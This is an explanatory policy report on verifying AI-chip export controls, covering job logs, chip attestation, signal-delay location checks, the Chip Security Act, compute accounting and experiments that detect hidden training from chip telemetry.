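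They expected the records to serve three purposes. Governments could follow trends in AI development using combined, anonymous figures. Regulators could connect large amounts of computing to real companies. After an incident, such as an AI system causing financial loss or physical harm, investigators could find out who had developed the system. The third purpose is closest to the case for a job log, because an investigator would need to connect a particular model to particular chips and dates.

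Under the proposal, regulators could receive general usage figures on request, but detailed records would stay with the provider unless an enforcement case or court proceeding required them. Heim and colleagues considered this highly feasible. The six providers they interviewed said companies often collect readings from servers and networks to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

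The paper also suggests that if a customer had used enough computing power to train one very large model, it could declare that it had trained several smaller ones instead, and the provider could check that declaration against its readings. A job log would make this easier because the customer could point to a separate entry for each model.

### How long to keep the records

The EAR has long required companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years from the export or, if later, from a known reexport or the end of the transaction. The National Law Review notes that BIS expects suppliers to keep the records they obtain about a data center's KYC checks. A supplier that completed a sale in December 2026 could therefore discard those records at the end of 2031, about when a five-year lease that began with the sale would expire.

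This retention period applies to transactions under the EAR, and a customer's training job is not normally such a transaction. If a new rental counts as a transfer, the operator would have to keep records of that transfer, but not a list of the jobs that follow. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal set a two-year retention period for customer records, and California's SB 1047 set a seven-year period.

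A long retention period is useful because a model can remain in use for years before anyone investigates its origins. The log itself needs little storage, since each entry is only a few lines plus the serial numbers. Telemetry takes far more space. One reading per second from each of 1,000 chips produces about 2.6 billion readings in 30 days for every quantity measured. An operator could keep the log for years and delete the detailed readings after a few months, but nobody could then recalculate the FLOP estimate from the original measurements.

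### Proposals for records of computing use

No known US bill or rule from 2025 or 2026 would require a log of every large job. The closest US proposal is still one the Commerce Department made in January 2024, which would have required reports on foreign customers' very large training runs.

Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that the Commerce Department collect figures from US cloud companies every six months on the total computing power they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small rentals to China could mean that developers were splitting up large projects to avoid reporting, or that they were sending small jobs abroad to free up chips at home for training. Officials would need customer and job records to find out which explanation was right.

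Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures could help officials estimate how many chips a site has and how heavily it uses them, but they would not identify the tenants or their jobs.

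## Proving which chips did the work and where they are

The log entry for the Singapore company's training job lists the serial numbers of 1,000 H100s, but an operator could have copied those numbers from an old invoice. The chips might be in another country or sitting unused in a warehouse. Two technical checks can reduce this doubt. Attestation confirms which chip is responding and what basic software it runs, and measuring signal delay gives a maximum distance to the chip.

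### Attestation step by step

An attestation is a statement that a chip signs with its own secret key. The manufacturer fixes a different key in each chip and designs the chip never to reveal it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the key, so anyone can test a signature without knowing the secret. A check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
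2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the challenge with its secret key and returns them with its certificate.
4. The verifier checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer, that the signature matches it, and that the fingerprint is the one the manufacturer expects.

The challenge stops an operator from reusing a valid reply after the chip is gone, because the old reply would contain the wrong number.

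Nvidia offers this check through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers. An Nvidia server compares each chip's reply with reference values the company created when building the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on request. It works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so Fleet Intelligence could monitor the Singapore company's H100s but could not attest them.

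A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with a known identity was running unaltered firmware at the time of the check. It does not cover the training program running on top of the firmware or the company that submitted the job. If all 2,304 B200s in Jakarta had passed, the results would have been the same whether INF Tech, Fudan University or Indosat itself was using them.

An operator could connect the two kinds of record by requesting an attestation when a job starts and storing the signed reply with the job number. This would give an auditor good evidence that the chips existed and were running at that time, but the auditor would still depend on the operator's scheduler to show that they were working on that job.

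### What Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and provides it free. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia publishes the agent's code so customers can inspect it, and says the agent cannot change a server's settings.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects:

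- the serial number and unique identifier of each AI chip, and an identifier for the server
- the versions of the firmware, driver and operating system
- the server's private and public internet addresses
- power use, temperature, memory use and errors
- how busy the chip's calculating units are, and how much data it exchanges with other chips

The list has no field for a user, a tenant or a job. Fleet Intelligence records chips and their condition, so it could supply the chip identifiers in a job log but none of the entries about who was responsible. Nvidia does suggest using the energy readings to identify which tenants consume the most power, but an operator would have to match the readings with its own list of tenants.

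Operators can also attach custom tags to machines. A provider that rents out whole servers could tag 125 of them with customer number 0417, and the inventory would then show which tenant had them. The tag would not distinguish between that tenant's jobs.

Location records have a similar weakness. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators sort their machines into "compute zones", such as data centers or countries. A new machine appears as unassigned until the operator chooses a zone, so the recorded location is self-reported.

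A server's public internet address is a more independent clue to its location, but operators can disguise it. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s at addresses registered to China, through monitoring software that the chips' owners had left open to the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the chips were somewhere else. A smuggler could also use a proxy to make a server in China appear to be in Malaysia.

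Nvidia has also developed a stronger method, software that estimates a chip's position from network delays (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its technology could prevent smuggling.

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

Nvidia's 30 November software requirement for neoclouds outside the United States extended an earlier one for Southeast Asian companies seeking official partner status. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

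Nvidia reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center processors. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson who referred in October to "tens of millions of GPUs" in approved countries. That would put coverage below 1 percent, although the larger figure may include chips that export controls do not cover.

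The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not given enough detail to estimate by how much. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the company did not say when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers, or what happens to a provider that refuses. The requirement may also miss some providers, since Nvidia might not count a telecommunications company such as Indosat as a neocloud.

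Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that installs the software. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the operator can change that period. An auditor who arrived in the third year of a five-year lease might find readings only for the most recent year.

### Measuring location by signal delay

Delay measurements can help check a chip's location without relying on the operator's word or an internet address. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined how regulators could use such methods to find missing chips and direct their investigations.

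The verifier sends a challenge from a server whose position it knows and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the distance to the chip has an upper limit:

maximum distance = (total time − processing time) × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request, and the chip needs 1 millisecond to prepare it, the signals spent 5 milliseconds traveling there and back. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 750 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds plus processing time. The verifier can therefore rule out Shenzhen without knowing exactly where the chip is. Signals in optical fiber travel at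 about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 500 kilometers.

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen can therefore appear farther from Singapore than it is, but not closer. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 5,850 kilometers of Singapore, a range that includes both Malaysia and much of China. Network congestion can also delay replies, so the verifier would repeat the measurement and use the fastest one. It could also narrow the possible area by measuring from servers in several cities, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

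The verifier also has to know which chip replied. Otherwise a company could move a chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to respond in its place. Attestation prevents this as long as only the real chip has the key that signs the reply. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100s.

Delay checks reveal little about chips in transit or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so a verifier cannot tell at first whether an unresponsive chip is waiting to be installed, broken or on its way to China.

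A successful location check also doesn't show what work a chip is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, presents this as a privacy advantage because the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without showing which models it trains. The group also says the software would not create a remote off switch. A delay check in Jakarta would have confirmed that INF Tech's rented chips were where Indosat said they were, but not what INF Tech used them for.

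### Attacks by someone who has the chip

Both attestation and delay checks depend on the chip's key staying secret. An attacker who copied the key could put it in another computer in Malaysia, which would pass the checks while the real chip worked in China.

Nvidia's protected computing mode, which provides the attestation, is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that such an attacker might be able to extract the key with a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits, or with a laser scanning microscope. Researchers have already used laser techniques to extract secrets from chips in the laboratory, but Tee and Happel do not report that anyone has extracted an Nvidia key.

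Physical access matters more here than in ordinary computer security because the chip's owner may be the attacker. A bank that rents a server worries mainly about outsiders, but a smuggler has the hardware in their own workshop and can spend months tampering with it.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their test program makes many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly between chips and serves as a fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many different starting numbers. A verifier could later send the chip one of those numbers and compare its reply with the recorded fingerprint. An old reply would be useless for a new number.

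The researchers tried this on 24 rented H200s, running each of two starting numbers 10 times per chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. This is encouraging, but a large cluster has tens of thousands of chips. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to test whether the fingerprints remain stable as chips age, change temperature or are moved.

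Another difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds, whereas the signal delay is a matter of milliseconds. An attacker who made the program run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal at the speed of light to travel another 4,350 kilometers each way. That is more than enough to hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize that an attacker might speed up the program this way. The method would need a much shorter or more predictable test to be useful for locating chips.

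Better hardware could make the key harder to reach. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls strong protection against tampering essential and lists it among the problems that need more research, since the attacker could be a government. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes guards, access controls and inspections to make sure the equipment is installed correctly. Chip keys and tamper-evident seals can add protection, but the design does not depend on them alone. Guards and inspections can also protect chips that customers already own, whereas new hardware takes years to replace old.

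Even an imperfect check may deter smugglers who need many chips. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large data center would have to fake them for thousands of chips. This argument would be much weaker if a single software flaw worked on all the chips, so that an attacker didn't have to open each one separately.

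### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most detailed comparison of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise described the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study assessed whether each of five kinds of check was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria.

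Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for effectiveness.

| Method | How it works | CSET's criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site and check serial numbers | Meets all four | High |
| Signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Meets all four | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in selected chips on request | Not secure enough | High |
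| Video inspection | Inspectors view the site remotely | Not secure enough | Medium |
| Inventory software | The operator's system lists its chips | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| GPS | The chip's position comes from satellites | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| Network topology | The chip's network connections suggest where it is | Not secure enough | Not rated |

The two studies differ most on mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate random, short-notice requests for the return of chips highly, perhaps because a company cannot easily return a chip it has sold. CSET's concern about security is also understandable, since a company could keep a few chips ready to send while most of its stock was elsewhere. How well the inspections worked would depend largely on whether the inspector chose the serial numbers and how soon the chips had to arrive.

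According to Nvidia's manuals, Fleet Intelligence combines inventory software with attestation. The signed attestation replies make its list of chips hard to fabricate, but the operator still assigns the compute zones. Fleet Intelligence would come closer to CSET's preferred method if Nvidia or BIS used trusted servers to time the replies.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, calculating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the delay checks.

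Combining inspections with delay checks makes sense because inspectors can follow up a suspicious delay, while a delay check can cover thousands of chips every day. Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme placed non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in a facility to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Asking each server to sign a fresh challenge would probably have exposed the copies.

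Feldgoise told Tavenner that delay checks have serious limitations and that no one can know how much smuggling they would deter. The checks would give BIS leads for investigations and make smugglers spend more to avoid detection, but they would not give BIS a complete count of diverted chips.

### How many chips go missing

The value of location checks depends partly on the scale of smuggling, which is very uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, equivalent to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

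Nvidia regards smuggling as insignificant. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed diversion of less than half of one percent. But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators discovered. Feldgoise says indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers have to guess how much remains hidden, and their totals change greatly depending on whether they guess half or nine-tenths.

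Trade records confirm that restricted chips reach China but do not show how many. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, company data and Southeast Asian trade data to trace purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the investigation identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips on regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, which is tiny compared with either estimate. The investigation also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, but that figure does not measure how much reached China.

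None of these figures includes legal rentals. Better location checks could increase demand for rented chips by making smuggled ones harder to get.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to cover controlled chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

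The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a choice of mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers physical measures as well as security features in software, firmware or hardware. The permitted mechanisms include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination and a signal-delay check. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists company attestations, meaning statements by a company rather than signed replies from a chip.

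Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that periodic audits need not be random. A company that knew the date could bring chips back for the inspection or, as in the Super Micro case, prepare copies. The Commerce Department could solve this by requiring audits at short notice, which the wording does not prevent.

The committee also extended several deadlines. The table shows the latest dates if the act became law in December 2026 with that version's deadlines unchanged.

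| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic security mechanism on exported chips | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if the department chooses to | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

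The original bill allowed 180 days for each of the first two steps. The basic mechanism must use techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, so the department could not require it to use tamper-proof hardware that manufacturers have yet to develop. The reporting rule would cover attempts to disable or fake a mechanism and cases where the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a prohibited destination.

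Another provision would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Auditors could then check an operator's inventory against an independent record. The record would be more useful for controlling rentals if the department counted both the company that bought the chip and the tenant as end users.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that November that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could do what the bill required. He said they told him this in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the publication's request for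 confirmation.

Foster's account is one side's memory of private conversations, but other evidence also weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. Engineers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s, and less than three weeks after Foster spoke, Nvidia began requiring some customers to use its own tracking software. The association's objection is stronger against requiring checks that a well-equipped attacker could not defeat, because researchers have not yet shown that such protection works at scale. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid operating license before it could connect.

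Congressional leaders have cleared the Chip Security Act for the 2027 defense bill. According to Eastland, negotiators made few changes to the act, which would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps that choice, the Commerce Department could accept the kind of inventory software that CSET found insufficiently secure, or require the signed and timed replies that CSET preferred.

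## Checking the records against what the chips did

Attestation can confirm that the 1,000 H100s in the Singapore company's log entry exist and run genuine firmware. The log can still be wrong in three ways, and each requires a different check.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered entry | The operator replaces customer 0417 with another customer in an old entry | Compare the entry with a fingerprint that an outsider already holds |
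| Missing job | A week of work on 1,000 chips has no entry | Add up the logged jobs and compare the total with the chips' capacity |
| False description | The entry describes a public chatbot, but the chips trained a new model | Measure how the chips behave, or re-run part of the job |

### Altered entries

A log can expose later changes if each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. A hash function calculates the fingerprint, and changing even one character of an entry produces a different one. Suppose the operator alters entry 200 so that it names another customer. The entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 201. To hide the change, the operator would have to rewrite every entry from 201 on.

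A computer can recompute the whole chain of fingerprints in seconds after an entry is changed, so the chain offers little protection if the operator holds the only copy. The operator also has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If an auditor receives it every evening, nobody can rewrite an earlier day's entries without creating a mismatch with the auditor's copy. The auditor doesn't need to read the entries to keep this evidence.

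A digital signature adds evidence of who created an entry, but an operator who holds the key can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. A key locked inside the chip would be better. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no protected log, and that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's activity counters.

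Fingerprints and signatures show that an entry hasn't changed since the operator wrote it, but not that it was true when written or that the operator logged every job.

### Missing jobs and compute accounting

To help find missing records, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that each chip sign a certificate for every job and keep a protected count of these certificates. If a chip's count is 212 and the log contains 211 of its certificates, one is missing. The count is only as trustworthy as the chip's security, and they doubt that current AI chips are secure enough.

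Compute accounting compares the logged jobs with the chips' total capacity. Suppose an auditor examines a 30-day month at a data center with 2,000 H100s.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Singapore company's training run | 720,000 |
| Other logged jobs | 480,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | 90,000 |
| Total explained | 1,290,000 |
| Capacity (2,000 chips × 720 hours) | 1,440,000 |
| Unexplained | 150,000 |

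The gap equals 1,000 chips working for a little over six days. At 40 percent utilization, they could have performed about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the Singapore company's run. If the operator says the chips were idle, electricity meters on the servers would help an auditor check.

The records are harder to check if the operator exaggerates a logged job to cover for a hidden one, because the chip-hours would then add up. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

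The first starts from the number of operations in the declared job and calculates how many chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

The Singapore company's run took about 1.0 × 10^24 operations. The formula accounts for all 720,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, but only 576,000 at 50 percent. If the auditor assumed 40 percent and the company achieved 50, the company could hide 144,000 chip-hours of other work. If the auditor assumed 50 percent and the company achieved 40, it would appear to be hiding the same amount even if it were honest. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilization, and suggest helping honest operators achieve it.

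The second method estimates operations from power use. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Training programs often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so the hardware may perform more operations than the declared job requires. Auditors would have to limit how much repetition they accept.

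The third method compares a job's power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. The auditor could learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips. Nobody yet knows how easily an operator could imitate that pattern while using fewer chip-hours.

The first two methods also need evidence that the declared operations took place. Large training runs save copies of the model along the way, so an auditor can choose two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If the result roughly matches the second copy, that stretch of the record is plausible. An exact match is hard to get because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. Researchers have tested defenses against forged records only on a limited scale.

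Even a small margin of error matters in a large data center. If an auditor could account for only 95 percent of the capacity of 36,000 B200s, the unaccounted 5 percent would equal 1,800 chips, with an aggregate TPP of about 65 million, more than five times the threshold in the remote access rule. Such compute accounting could rule out a secret run that occupied most of the site, but not a hidden tenant large enough to require a license.

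It also covers only chips that the auditor knows about, so it depends on the inventory and location checks.

### A second processor that signs the records

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would take control of the records away from the operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that all the chip's data would pass through. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign valid records.

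The second processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work. In the Singapore company's run, each of the 1,000 processors would sign for about 10^21 operations. The processors could combine these receipts into one for 10^24 operations, or into a statement that the run used fewer than 10^25 operations. An auditor could check that statement without seeing the code, the data or the exact total.

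The same receipts would support compute accounting, in which a data center shows that its receipts, including those for idle time, add up to its full capacity and that none belong to a forbidden run. Petrie and colleagues call these mechanisms rough sketches. One open problem is that computation done elsewhere could enter a run uncounted, in what looks like ordinary training data.

Building the processor into new AI chips would also take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Part II* of the same study that chips with the feature would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. If work began in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding the processor to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the card that connects them to the network, would be faster. But an attacker might find an added part easier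 to separate from the chip than a built-in one.

### Network taps and repeated calculations

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Stock exchanges already use such equipment, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use taps to check AI data centers in five steps:

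1. A tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, calculates fingerprints of the data and sends only the fingerprints to the outside verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data and lists which fingerprints belong to which job.
3. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data center.
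4. Those computers check the fingerprints and repeat the declared calculations.
5. They release a short verdict, but only if the operator's and verifier's machines agree.

The operator fails outright if the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint. A different result from a repeated calculation is more ambiguous, because a technical fault could have caused it. The draft leaves open how the two sides would settle such a dispute.

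Selecting records at random keeps the number of checks manageable. If 1 percent of the records concealed undeclared work, a verifier who checked 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one false record. With 50 checks, the chance would be about 39 percent. The sealed computers would still have to recognize that record as false.

Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model to users as a self-contained group, so a network tap at the group's edge captures the questions and answers. The chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, and a tap at the edge captures little of it. The verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its internal connections. A single internal connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Establishing from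 such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

FlexHEGs and MIRI's taps both address agreements between rival states that expect each other to cheat. A Malaysian cloud company that wants to buy more Nvidia chips has stronger reasons to cooperate. BIS or a supplier could start with chip-hour totals, electricity meters and occasional inspections for such a company, using existing technology. These checks would catch careless record keeping and large gaps, but not carefully falsified records.

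### Two experiments on recognizing training

A tenant might declare that its chips answer questions for a public chatbot but use them to train a model. The chip-hours in its records may still be correct, so an auditor needs evidence of what kind of work the chips did. Training has a physical signature because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The program has to calculate how to adjust the model as well as produce an answer.

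Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary telemetry is enough to recognize it. They took nine readings from each chip once a second:

- how busy the chip and its memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data moving in and out of the chip

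They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognize training in short stretches of telemetry. It was 98.2 percent accurate, recognizing 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of everything else.

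The classifier also worked on chip models it had not seen before. When the researchers left out one model at a time, accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99 percent for every model. A provider would therefore not need to start again with each new Nvidia generation, as long as future chips resemble those in the study.

In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise the work. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. To simulate a new disguise, they left one type at a time out of the training examples and tested the classifier on that type. Average detection was 92.2 percent, but only about 43 percent for the hardest type, which they had designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier. An operator or regulator would therefore have good reason to keep the details of its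 classifier secret.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and measured the current 10 million times a second. Their main dataset had 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Labeling every recording as training would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

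The researchers also made 680 recordings of four disguises. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the other only 48 to 88 percent of the time. When they added a rule that checks for one brief power pattern typical of training, detection rose to at least 98 percent. They had designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would detect a new one. The rule also produced some extra false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set it.

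The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report speeds. A developer that lost half its speed would have to rent the chips for twice as long, which might deter it more than the risk of detection.

### How many alarms would be false

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a month and 100 of them are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and about 303 (3.06 percent) of the other 9,900. About a quarter of the 402 alarms would be correct. In the experiment, 97 percent of alarms were correct because most of the runs were training.

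These counts are approximate because the published rates apply to 30-second stretches of telemetry, and a job may last for weeks. A provider could wait for repeated alarms before acting, which would remove random errors but wouldn't help with a legitimate job that resembles training from start to finish. The provider could also make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

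Examining only large jobs works better for export controls. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips to matter, and 100 of those were training, the same rates would give 99 correct alarms and three false ones. The provider's staff could investigate all 102 alarms.

A correct alarm would show that chips trained a model but not who it was for, which is also a limit of a valid credential. The studies also did not test whether a classifier could distinguish training a recommender system from training a language model, a distinction that matters for the exception in the remote access rule. Baker and colleagues consider such classification useful as a supplement but too coarse to verify detailed rules.

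### From eight chips to a cluster

Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with up to eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Neither study tested a training run spread over many servers. The Singapore company's job would occupy 125 eight-chip servers, and a run of 10^26 operations could occupy thousands.

Large runs may be easier to recognize because chips that train a model together have to exchange data in regular patterns. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that used several chips. But data travels between servers over different equipment than it does between chips inside one server, and the researchers expect disguises to behave differently across servers. They also did not test low-level programs written to mislead the classifier, chips from other manufacturers, or chatbots serving many users at once. The lack of a chatbot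 test matters because a busy chatbot is what a tenant could most plausibly claim to be running.

The other methods have had even less testing. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. According to MIRI's draft, engineers still need to validate its arrangement of taps and determine whether they can reliably copy traffic on the fastest connections. None of these studies reports a full trial in which auditors reconciled every chip-hour of a working cluster with its job log.

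### Who controls the readings

The experiments are most relevant to a tenant that rents computing power on machines the provider manages. The tenant chooses the program but can't change what the provider's monitoring software reads, so it has to disguise the work itself, which slows the work down.

An operator that owns the machines can run its job unchanged and falsify the readings, for example by replaying telemetry from an innocent job. A better classifier would not help, because it would correctly identify the innocent job. A tenant that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system may have much of the same power, so the provider should not rely on readings from the tenant's software. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence raises a similar concern, because its agent runs on the operator's servers.

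Rahman and Tajdari therefore set three conditions for using their method against an operator. The chip must protect the readings from tampering, a key in the hardware must sign the readings sent to the verifier, and the verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Without these protections, a regulator would have to trust the operator to report its telemetry honestly.

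An external power probe does not rely on the operator's software. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that an auditor would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence at the site. The probe would also need protection from tampering by the operator.

Monfared and colleagues tried another approach that does not require trusting the operator or the chip. A verifier sends the chip difficult calculations and times the answers. A chip busy with other work takes longer to respond, so delays can reveal undeclared work. The method indicates how busy a chip is but not what it is doing, and the calculations use power and computing time. The researchers present the results as clues rather than proof.

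Employees may notice things that instruments don't detect. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, and Baker and colleagues argue that large AI projects involve enough people for whistleblower programs and interviews to be useful. However, a small, loyal team could still keep a secret.

### Runs divided among accounts and providers

A large training run can stay hidden even when every log is accurate and complete, if each log contains only part of it. In the simplest case, the run is split between two accounts at one provider, for example by two subsidiaries of a Shanghai company that each rent 500 H100s. The provider can check whether its KYC files list the same ultimate parent for both accounts, and whether the two groups of servers exchange data as if they were working on one job.

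When a training run is split across several providers, no single company has records of the whole run. In the earlier example of a run that reached 10^26 operations by moving between three providers, each log recorded only a third of the total. Compute accounting would show no discrepancy, because every chip-hour at each provider would have an entry. The remote access rule adds up computing power across linked data centers, but no known US rule requires unconnected providers to combine their job logs.

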